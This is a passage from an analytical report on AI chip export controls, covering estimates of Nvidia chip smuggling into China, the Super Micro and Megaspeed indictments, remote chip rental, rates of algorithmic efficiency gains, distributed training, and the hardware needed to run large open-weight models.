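| ChinaTalk | – | 216,000 | – | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 159,000 | 480,000 |

ChinaTalk estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years together, about a third less than Epoch. Epoch assumes both more chips and better ones. It estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, whereas ChinaTalk expected more H100s. The evidence favours Epoch on the mix of chips, because the *Financial Times* found in mid-2025 that Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, was the most sought-after and most widely available model on the black market.

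The mix of chips explains much of the difference between the medians, but the wide range around each median comes from uncertainty about how much smuggling goes undetected. The three estimates confirm one another less than they seem to, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch took much of its resale model from CNAS.

Customs data provide evidence independent of indictments and dealers' stories. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have a reason to deceive Malaysian customs, which might stop the shipment, but much less reason to deceive Chinese customs. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, which would be roughly 100,000 chips at the prices in the Super Micro case.

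Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, though, such as differences in how countries treat goods that only pass through, and not every server holds AI chips. The gap is therefore good evidence of a large unrecorded trade but weaker evidence of how many restricted chips were in it. One seizure, worth less than half of one percent of the gap, shows how such a gap can arise. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport opened a consignment declared as computer parts and found 72 servers with AI chips worth about $13 million, waiting for re-export, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026).

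### The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Yih-Shyan Liaw is a co-founder of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang Chang worked for the company, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. Epoch converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents.

Prosecutors say the servers went first to a company that could not store or use so many, and that brokers then sent most of them on to China. The prosecutors gave a value for only some of those shipments, the $510 million worth that allegedly reached China in April and May 2025. Grunewald, citing press reports, identifies the first buyer as OBON, a firm in Bangkok. He points out that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

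On 8 December 2026 the US Department of Justice announced an expanded indictment in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). It adds Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, and connects the case to Megaspeed. Prosecutors allege that Shao financed purchases of servers and coordinated their shipment to China. According to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026), they also allege that the defendants hid the real customers behind a pass-through company and set up dummy servers for inspectors after the real ones had left. When Super Micro's compliance staff raised concerns, Liaw allegedly pressed them to hurry their review.

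In one transaction, Liaw allegedly had a broker use a Japanese front company to buy more than 1,000 servers, some with Blackwell chips, and ship them to Megaspeed (Farrell, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*, 2026). The US attorney in charge of the case says some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026).

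No jury has heard these allegations. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao are fugitives. Sun pleaded guilty in October. Prosecutors say the defendants misled Super Micro about where the servers were going. The company has dismissed several employees and maintains that senior managers knew nothing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation*.

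Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the American government's request, it found about 86,000 of the chips but could not find the other 50,000. According to Grunewald, two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters or officials that they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

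Nvidia later said that it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many were there. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia had "counted every one". Megaspeed denies smuggling and says its business is lawful. An audit did not account for the 50,000 chips, but that finding is disputed, and nobody has shown that the chips went to China.

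In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. He said he had not believed that Megaspeed was doing so, and he promised to keep investigating. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also told the committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." In May 2025 he had said that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. His change of position is some evidence of smuggling, because Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to keep doubting it.

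Five days later, prosecutors described Megaspeed in the new indictment as a company that "purports to provide legitimate cloud computing services" but also helps divert Nvidia technology. Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants. Oreskovic (2026) notes in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* that prosecutors accuse neither Nvidia nor Huang of taking part.

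The indictment complicates Epoch's count, which treated the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases as separate. If some of Super Micro's servers went to Megaspeed, Epoch may have counted a few chips twice. The overlap looks small, because these servers usually hold eight chips each, so a thousand of them would hold about 8,000. Epoch's total of alleged diversions would fall much more, by about 111,000 H100-equivalents, or two-fifths, if Nvidia really found the missing chips.

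Other cases follow a similar pattern. Singaporean prosecutors accuse the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, of running a smuggling operation, which he denies. Epoch estimates that the case involves about 10,000 chips. Chinese financing filings describe Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, as renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. The distributor had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. Grunewald observes that in most of these cases, a little-known company orders far more chips than its business seems to need and gets them anyway.

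Confirmed quantities are tiny compared with the figure of 660,000. One of them, which Epoch takes from a plea deal in a case involving a company called Hao Global, is 1,776 H100s. Smuggling is well established and very likely large in scale, but the 660,000 figure rests mostly on unproven allegations and assumptions about undetected smuggling.

The Megaspeed case also bears on whether anyone can make suppliers refuse a dangerous buyer. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because, Huang said, the company seemed unwilling to let inspectors look at some of the boxes. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed still imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after that (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). A monopolist can refuse buyers it recognises, but it doesn't always know who they are. Nvidia sells much of its output through server makers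 and distributors, and Huang told senators that leaks probably came from a "customer's customer's customer".

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use advanced chips without importing them, through remote access, which means renting chips in another country and sending work to them over the internet. Grunewald explains that this is generally legal under American rules as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. Some restrictions on uses and on blacklisted customers still apply.

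Megaspeed's stated business was of this kind. It installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. The rule about headquarters can be a weak barrier in practice. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. Reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and heard that most of the directors were based in China.

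Customers don't need a fast connection to use chips abroad. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the trip, and Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking the facts, according to Fortune (2025).

The American government has some power over chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which it loses when chips are smuggled into China. Rented chips stay in countries it can put pressure on, and their owner can cut off a customer. But a trained model is a file that can be copied to China and run there, so cutting off access to the chips prevents only further work on them.

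Grunewald judges that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Combined with Epoch's median estimate for smuggling, that would mean China rents roughly 300,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents. This range is rough because Epoch's figures stop at the end of 2025 and Grunewald was writing in November 2026. Still, the law as written may allow a large part of the leakage, since Chinese companies can legally rent chips, and better customs inspections would not prevent that.

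### China's share of the world's compute

Published figures for China's share range from about 5% to about 10%, mainly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% of world compute at the end of 2025 | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland Chinese customers bought | Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad |
| About 10% of compute since 2022 | Chips that ended up in China, judging by customs records and Chinese production | Chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent |
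| About 3% of world compute at the end of 2025 | The median estimate of smuggled chips | Everything else |

The 5% figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Adding 3% for smuggled chips brings the total to about 8%, and a rough allowance for rented chips brings it to about 10%. If smuggling is at the top of Epoch's range, the total would be closer to 15%. The customs-based figure of 10% may already include many smuggled chips, since Chinese customs records them like any others, so adding the smuggling estimate could count some of them twice.

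China is far behind on any of these figures. By the customs-based measure, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Google alone holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total and several times Epoch's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China. Epoch doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips China would need to close much of the gap.

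Export controls look less effective if the worry is that China will have enough computing power to cross a fixed danger threshold. Epoch compares its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents with the entire stock held at the time by xAI, one of the leading American developers. The smuggled chips are presumably scattered among many owners, so they don't give China the equivalent of another xAI. But a government that could gather even a fraction of them in one place could train very capable models.

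### Quantity, cost and delay

Export controls have been most effective at limiting how many advanced chips reach China. Even so, smuggling has exceeded the few tens of thousands of chips that Amodei had in mind in January 2025. Epoch's median estimate implies that smugglers moved more than $10 billion worth of chips in two years, at manufacturers' prices, and that most of them went unnoticed. Amodei had thought that smuggling on this scale would be hard to hide. His larger claim, that smugglers could not supply millions of chips, has held up better, because nobody has found evidence that they do.

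Smuggled chips also cost more. Epoch estimates they can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a company with a fixed budget gets half to two-thirds as many. The markup is a real burden for a business but a small one for a security service that needs a few hundred chips.

Chips bought legally could be worse value than smuggled ones. China paid almost $18 billion for H20s with the combined processing speed of about 220,000 H100s, or roughly $80,000 per H100-equivalent. A smuggled H100 at double its usual price would cost about $50,000. The H20's fast memory made it better value for inference, but anyone who wanted to train a model had a strong incentive to buy on the black market.

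Delay is harder to see in individual purchases. Prosecutors date the first alleged diversions of B200s to April 2025, when Blackwell was still Nvidia's newest generation. The H200, from the generation before, did not reach China legally in any quantity until the summer of 2026, so a buyer with money and contacts could get better chips sooner by breaking American law than by buying legally. The controls delay buyers who need hundreds of thousands of chips, because they have to collect them in many small lots, wait for Huawei to make enough, or rent chips.

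The applications to sell 3.4 million H200s are one clue to how many chips China would have without the controls. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so those chips would have provided nearly three times as much compute as China had bought legally or made for itself by the end of 2025. But sellers may apply for far more than they expect to deliver, and Chinese companies might not have had the money to buy them all. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Low revenue would limit their purchases even in an open market, though a shortage of chips may be one reason their revenue is low.

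Beijing has also limited chip imports, so some of China's shortfall since mid-2025 is its government's choice, although that choice might be a response to the American controls.

One also can't simply subtract smuggled chips from the number the controls kept out, because some evidently replaced chips that Chinese companies would otherwise have bought legally. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion worth were smuggled between April and July 2025, while the H20 ban was in force, and black-market demand seemed to fall when Washington lifted the ban. Sales of the H200 after Washington allowed them don't show how much China would buy whenever American law permits it. They mainly reflect how much Beijing would let in, since it limited imports for most of 2026.

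## What do more efficient algorithms do to hardware controls?

Export controls limit how many chips a buyer can get, but what those chips can do also depends on software. Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less compute. A stock of chips too small today may therefore be large enough in a few years, even if the buyer gets no more. This weakens the premise that a refused buyer has no adequate substitute, because better algorithms can partly replace chips and customs officers cannot stop them at the border.

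### How quickly a shortfall closes

Algorithmic efficiency is a measure of how little compute a developer needs to train a model to a given level of ability. Suppose a dangerous ability takes C0 operations when a leading developer first achieves it, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. After t years, the compute needed is

C(t) = C0 / g^t

Suppose training a model takes C0 operations today, and more efficient algorithms divide that requirement by g each year. If g is 3, the requirement falls to a third after one year and a ninth after two. A group that can supply only B operations has to wait log(C0/B) / log(g) years before it can train the model itself.

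Suppose an ability first takes 10^26 operations to train, and a group has 256 H100s. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, but training never keeps chips fully busy. At an assumed 40% use, the group gets about 8 × 10^23 operations in 90 days, about 125 times too few. If g is the factor by which better algorithms reduce the operations needed each year, the shortfall closes in about 4.4 years when g is 3, 2.1 years when it is 10, and 1.2 years when it is 60. Published estimates of g range from roughly 3 to 60.

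A state with 100,000 H100s already has enough compute, since it could do 10^26 operations in about a month. (There are probably several times that many smuggled chips in China, though they are scattered among many owners.) For such a state, better algorithms only affect how many of these models it can train and how good they are.

The formula also gives the delay from a chip control. Cutting a group's compute to a tenth delays the group by 2.1 years if g is 3, one year if g is 10, and just under seven months if g is 60. Each further tenfold cut adds only the same delay.

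A group that can replace its chips with newer ones will catch up sooner than in these figures, while one that lacks good data or skilled engineers will take longer. The formula covers only the final training run, so it ignores failed attempts. It also assumes that g stays the same from year to year, which is doubtful.

### Access and performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models who benefits when training gets cheaper. In the model, hardware determines how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations produce. Both rates improve over time, which has two effects.

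- **Access effect:** a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it.
- **Performance effect:** a given budget buys more performance, for large developers as well as small ones.

The access effect can be large. Training a program to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but $5 by 2021.

To show the two effects together, Pilz and colleagues imagine a very large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large developer becomes able to train one first, then the company and eventually the individual. By then, the large developer has moved on to abilities that the other two can't afford to develop.

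This account assumes that everyone spends the same amount each year, benefits equally from efficiency gains, and can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues accept that none of these assumptions is true. The largest developers have increased their spending much faster than others and keep many of their best methods secret, which widens their lead. But developers also release model weights, and spies may steal them, so a small group can sometimes get an ability without training a model.

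Some dangerous abilities may never need much compute. AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 took in the same year. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. The group with 256 H100s could do 10^20 operations in about a quarter of an hour, so a shortage of chips wouldn't stop it from training a model of that size.

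### How fast are algorithms improving?

Nobody can observe g directly, so researchers infer it from models that companies have already trained. They often have to guess how much compute those models took.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted equations to more than 200 language model test results from 2012 to 2023 to separate the gains from larger models and more data from the gains from better methods. They estimated that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, so g was about 3. The 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a g between 1.8 and 5.3.

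*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest estimate. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten tests. For each level of ability, Scher measured how quickly the smallest amount of training compute used to reach it fell. The results ranged from 2-fold a year at one level to 30,000-fold at another. The median was 16-fold, and an average weighted toward the levels Scher trusted most was about 60-fold. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

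As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth as much compute to train, and did better on tests. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given performance would fall about 40-fold a year. Training the newer model took about 7.8 × 10^23 operations, almost exactly what the group with 256 H100s can do in 90 days. The older model would have taken the group about two and a half years. The group would also need Alibaba's data and skill.

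One critic objected that the estimate relied too much on models such as xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had used so much compute to make up for poor efficiency that almost any later model would look efficient by comparison. Scher repeated the analysis without Grok 3 and another suspect model. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44, and the critic withdrew the objection. The critic still thought the estimate too high, partly because developers increasingly prepare their models for the tests. For the following year, the critic forecast a 13-fold fall in compute and Scher a 20-fold fall, and they agreed that 3 was too low.

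The estimates of 3 and 60 differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked only at pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Scher's test scores also reflect later training, which teaches models to follow instructions and reason through problems. This later training has improved a lot since 2023. Some newer models also do better because they run for longer on each question, which moves some of the computation from training to inference.

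Scher was also measuring catch-up, which is how quickly anyone can reproduce an ability that somebody has already achieved. Followers know the ability is possible, and they can train on a stronger model's answers (distillation). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. The follower's total doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model.

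Anson Ho, who wrote that essay, also led the 2024 study that put g at 3. His best guess is now 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he warns that his estimate could change from day to day. A 10-fold yearly gain would mean that methods became a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two models with fairly similar designs. Ho doubts that algorithms alone could explain this and thinks much of the gain came from better training data.

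### Do the gains appear only at large scale?

A small group may not get the same efficiency gains from new algorithms as a large company. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without innovations from the past decade. Their tests, combined with estimates from other studies, could explain less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency, whereas the estimate by Ho and colleagues implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

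Much of the difference may come from innovations that help more as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach the best level in the comparison. They extended this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly what a notable model used in 2023, and added the gains from the other innovations. The total gain was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. Most of it came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

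They conclude that large developers have gained far more from new algorithms than small developers have. But their small scale is 10^16 operations, which a single H100 can do in under half a minute. They put the decade's gain at that scale at perhaps 20-fold. The group with 256 H100s has about 60 times as much compute as a notable model used in 2023, so it would already benefit from these innovations. It could still miss out on future ones if they work well only at 10^26 operations or more.

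The extrapolation is also long. According to Epoch AI, the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, so the 2023 figure is more than 10,000 times beyond them.

Gundlach and colleagues also find that g depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline, which is another reason not to treat it as a constant. One popular variant of the transformer activates only part of its network for each word. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year as developers build larger models, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about twofold, a growth rate of zero. A high g measured against old methods therefore doesn't guarantee any further improvement on current ones.

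The lowest estimate, from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, leaves out gains from better data and larger models. The last column shows how long the group with 256 H100s would have to wait under each estimate.

| Estimate | What it measures | g | Years to close a 125-fold shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Better algorithms, with data and model size fixed | 1.6 | 10.3 |
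| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023, from individual innovations | 2.1 | 6.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023, from test results | 3 | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10 | 2.1 |
| Scher, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 | 1.7 |
| Scher, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60 | 1.2 |

Catch-up is the right measure for a refused buyer who wants to copy an existing ability, so a g of around 10 or more seems the better guide, assuming the buyer can get good data and learn from stronger models. Otherwise, the lower estimates are more realistic.

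### Can chip controls slow the research?

If the best innovations need a lot of compute, chip controls might reduce g itself. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reports that three innovations that help at any scale together made training a small language model (165 million parameters) about 3.5 times as efficient. He credits innovations that depend on large scale, above all the transformer, with gains of 10- to 50-fold or more. He concludes that hardware controls will slow algorithmic progress but probably won't stop it.

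His example of progress under controls is DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million chip-hours on the more powerful H100.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Using the papers that introduced them, Barnett estimated how many operations the experiments used and how fast the hardware was. A quarter of the innovations took almost no operations to develop, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation.

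Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under a strict cap on computing resources. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half, as would a cap at the hardware capacity of eight H100s. Barnett infers that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

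The study probably understates how much compute research takes, because published papers leave out most failed experiments and many innovations need larger tests later. It also doesn't cover the secret methods of the leading companies. But researchers under a compute cap would waste less. The number of operations behind a typical innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, which would be out of reach for a small laboratory but not for a large state.

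Josephson and Barnett seem to disagree, but the history of the transformer fits both accounts. Its inventors trained all their models on a single machine with eight chips, each far slower than an H100. Other researchers learned only later how much the transformer gained from scale. A cap might not have prevented its discovery, but it could have delayed people in learning how useful it was.

Many buyers who are refused chips don't need to do their own research on efficient algorithms. If companies elsewhere publish their methods, a state or a criminal group can read them. Chip controls can slow the spread of algorithms only by slowing the people who invent them, and most of those people work for companies that can buy as many chips as they can afford.

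### Training on scattered chips

Developers normally train a large model in one place, because the chips have to exchange updates after every small step. A method called DiLoCo reduces this traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps and then send out only the accumulated changes. The system averages the changes from all the sites and updates every copy before training resumes.

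*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that researchers have used this approach for models of up to 10 billion parameters, with as little as one five-hundredth of the usual communication. Most of their tests measured how well the models predict text, so there is less evidence about how well the models do useful tasks.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) presents a newer version that copes better with breakdowns. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how researchers used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The method needed 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary distributed training, and the model did as well on standard tests as one trained in a single data centre. The sites can use different generations of chips, and a failure at one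 doesn't stop the others.

It may be possible to train larger models over slow connections. *DiLoCoX* (2025) presents a system for doing this with models of more than 100 billion parameters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites evidence that these methods work better as models grow and, in some settings, outperform ordinary training.

None of this reduces the number of operations a model needs. Thirty-two sites with eight H100s each have no more compute than one site with 256, and they would still have only 1/125 of what the earlier example requires. The method helps a buyer hide chips and pool those it can't bring together. That could help a government whose smuggled chips are spread around the country, but it is less useful to a cartel, which could hide 256 chips in one building.

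The method is also a problem for rules that depend on finding large data centres. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that someone could train a dangerous model on many clusters, each too small for inspectors to monitor. More efficient training would require fewer of these clusters.

### Supercomputer controls in the 1990s

The United States has tried before to control computers by their power. It required licences to export computers above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to countries such as China and Russia. It kept raising the threshold as computers improved. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, reports seven revisions since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold rise. According to GAO, the president set the threshold at 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, and by January 2002 it was 190,000.

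Buyers could also link several weaker machines into a cluster. GAO reported in December 2000 that other countries' growing ability to do this had made the controls ineffective at keeping powerful computing from their militaries. The State Department agreed in 2002, but a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster was less capable than a single high-performance computer. The argument over distributed training is similar, although AI developers already design their models to run on thousands of linked chips.

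Technology was only part of the reason these controls weakened. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the government had relaxed them in 1996 on the basis of a study that lacked evidence for its claim that exports of such computers could not be controlled. In December 2001, officials justified raising the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that machines of that power would be widely available by early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies they had named and found only one that made such a machine. The officials had relied on information from an industry that regarded China as its most important long-term market.

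Commercial pressure probably also contributed to the thousandfold rise, along with better technology. By the rule of thumb that chip performance doubles every two years, chips would have improved only about 16-fold in eight years, though makers could also put more processors in each machine.

More efficient algorithms create a problem for AI controls that the supercomputer controls mostly didn't have. As ordinary chips get faster, governments have reason to raise the threshold so that they don't have to license every computer, but better algorithms give them reason to lower it, because a dangerous model then needs less compute. Barnett argues that governments could probably no longer control AI through compute if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. In the earlier example, one H100 running for 90 days could reach the original ability after 9.4 years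 if g is 3, 4.5 years if it is 10, and 2.5 years if it is 60. Such rates may not last that long, though the higher ones would need to last only a few years.

### What a lead can protect

Defenders of chip controls can reasonably reply that companies with many chips also benefit from better algorithms. Epoch AI made this argument after DeepSeek's success led many people to predict that demand for chips would fall. When algorithms improve, a large training run produces a better model, so companies have more reason to pay for one. Spending on AI compute had risen more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. DeepSeek-V3's main innovations should also work at the largest scales, so a company with more chips could copy them and benefit more. Distillation, however, mostly helps followers.

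This reply works if the controls aim to preserve a relative lead. If a leader has 100 times as much compute as a follower, and algorithmic efficiency grows at the same rate g for both, the ratio stays the same over time.

But if algorithms keep improving, the follower still crosses a fixed danger threshold eventually, as in Amodei's invented example. The date depends on the follower's compute, the height of the threshold, and g. With the 100-fold difference, the follower crosses 4.2 years after the leader if g is 3, two years after if g is 10, and just over one year after if g is 60. If the leader had spent more, it would have crossed earlier, but the follower would still cross on the same day, or possibly sooner if it distilled the leader's model or copied its methods.

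A lead can still be useful after that if the leader uses it for defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a better model could find and fix software weaknesses before attackers with weaker models exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one designed.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) doubt that the lead itself will last. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, they argue that the returns to extra compute diminish so much that developers on small budgets will eventually come close to the best. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a summary of their work, describes a comparison of two developers who each start with $1,000 of compute. One increases its spending 3.6-fold every year, while the "meek" one keeps spending $1,000.

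The gap between the two developers can shrink even as the leader outspends its rival. Suppose, in round numbers, that better algorithms and cheaper hardware quadruple the effective compute both get per dollar each year. Suppose also that a model's avoidable error in predicting text is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15, and that both developers start with an error of 1. The gap between their errors peaks at about 0.24 after three and a half years. After ten years the leader is spending about 370,000 times as much as its rival, but the gap has shrunk to 0.11 because both errors are approaching zero.

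A small gap in error may still matter a great deal. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows that whether the gap closes depends on how one measures ability. If the measure has a maximum, such as 100% of questions right, the gap must eventually close. If it has no maximum, the paper proves that, under mild conditions, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly.

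Their example compares two software engineers who use AI. One wants correct code for short tasks of a fixed length, and will see less and less difference between cheap and expensive models. The other wants to hand over the longest task that a model can reliably finish, and will keep benefiting from more compute. Even on a single test, the gap between two models can look small or large depending on the measure. A model that gets 99.99% of questions right scores barely higher than one that gets 99%, but makes a hundredth as many mistakes. By their estimate, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.

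If a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, a better model elsewhere makes no difference to a group that has already reached that level. Wars and contests between hackers and defenders are different because each side needs to beat the other. The MIT summary acknowledges that small differences in performance can have large effects in such contests, and that a side with exponentially growing compute might keep pulling ahead, at least until both sides approach perfect play.

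## How much hardware does it take to run a capable model?

A group that can't train a powerful model may still be able to run one that someone else trained. Barnett estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but that a cluster of only a few chips can run it. Controls on training therefore limit who can make such a model, but once the weights are available, anyone with them and a few chips can use it without paying to train it. To prevent that, a government would have to control very small numbers of chips, including many that people already own.

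Training takes so many chips because it requires far more calculation than running the model. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a rule of thumb, producing a token takes two operations for each parameter the model uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time needs about 2 × 10^14 operations for a 1,000-token answer, which an H100 running at full speed could do in a fifth of a second. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token of training data. Training the same model on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, 90 billion times as many as the answer.

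### The memory arithmetic

For inference, memory usually matters more than calculating speed. The chips have to hold all the weights at once to answer quickly, and the space this takes is easy to work out:

size of the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 500 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Barnett gives about the same figure for the weights of the top open models. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes of fast memory, so the weights fit on one server. The remaining 128 gigabytes hold the model's working data, which grows with the length of the text and the number of users.

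The largest open-weight models no longer fit on that server. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 2 bytes each they would take up 5.6 terabytes and fill five servers, but Moonshot published most of them at half a byte. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report, describes running the model on two servers. The weights took up 103 gigabytes on each chip and left 38 for working data. The user reports that one program failed because of a memory fault on these chips, so running the model takes some skill.

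A single server with newer chips is enough to run a capable model. The download page for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 for Dell customers lists a Dell machine with Nvidia B300s as compatible. Each B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them have 2.3 terabytes.

Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for K3. The Chinese technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, estimated that this hardware costs about 17 million yuan (well over $2 million) and draws nearly 45 kilowatts. That is far beyond the means of a household but within reach of a medium-sized company. A company with many customers needs the larger system to serve them quickly, while a group with a few users who are willing to wait could manage with the 16 chips.

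Barnett thinks it takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, which is 625 to 6,250 times as many as the 16 in a small system. The group with 256 H100s would need years of algorithmic progress to train a 10^26-operation model, but its chips have about 20 terabytes of memory. That is enough to run nine copies of K3 today, each with the same working room as in the user's report. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips smuggled into China have the combined computing speed of about 40,000 16-chip systems.

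### Lower precision and smaller models

Rounding a model's parameters lets them be stored in less memory. Going from 2 bytes per parameter to half a byte cuts the memory to a quarter, usually with a small loss of quality, but heavier rounding reduces quality more. Moonshot has already done most of the rounding for K3, so users can't save much more memory this way.

K3 also reduces calculation by dividing most of its parameters into 896 groups, called experts. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, the model uses only 16 of them at a time. It uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, less than 4% of the total. This makes K3 much faster and cheaper to run, but it doesn't reduce the memory needed, since the next token may require different experts.

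A smaller model needs less memory and computation. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents an open-weight model with 375 billion parameters. It did better than one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a test of using software tools, and better than two versions on a test with a banking scenario. Its main weakness was expert-level science, which would matter to anyone who wanted help with specialist work such as biology.

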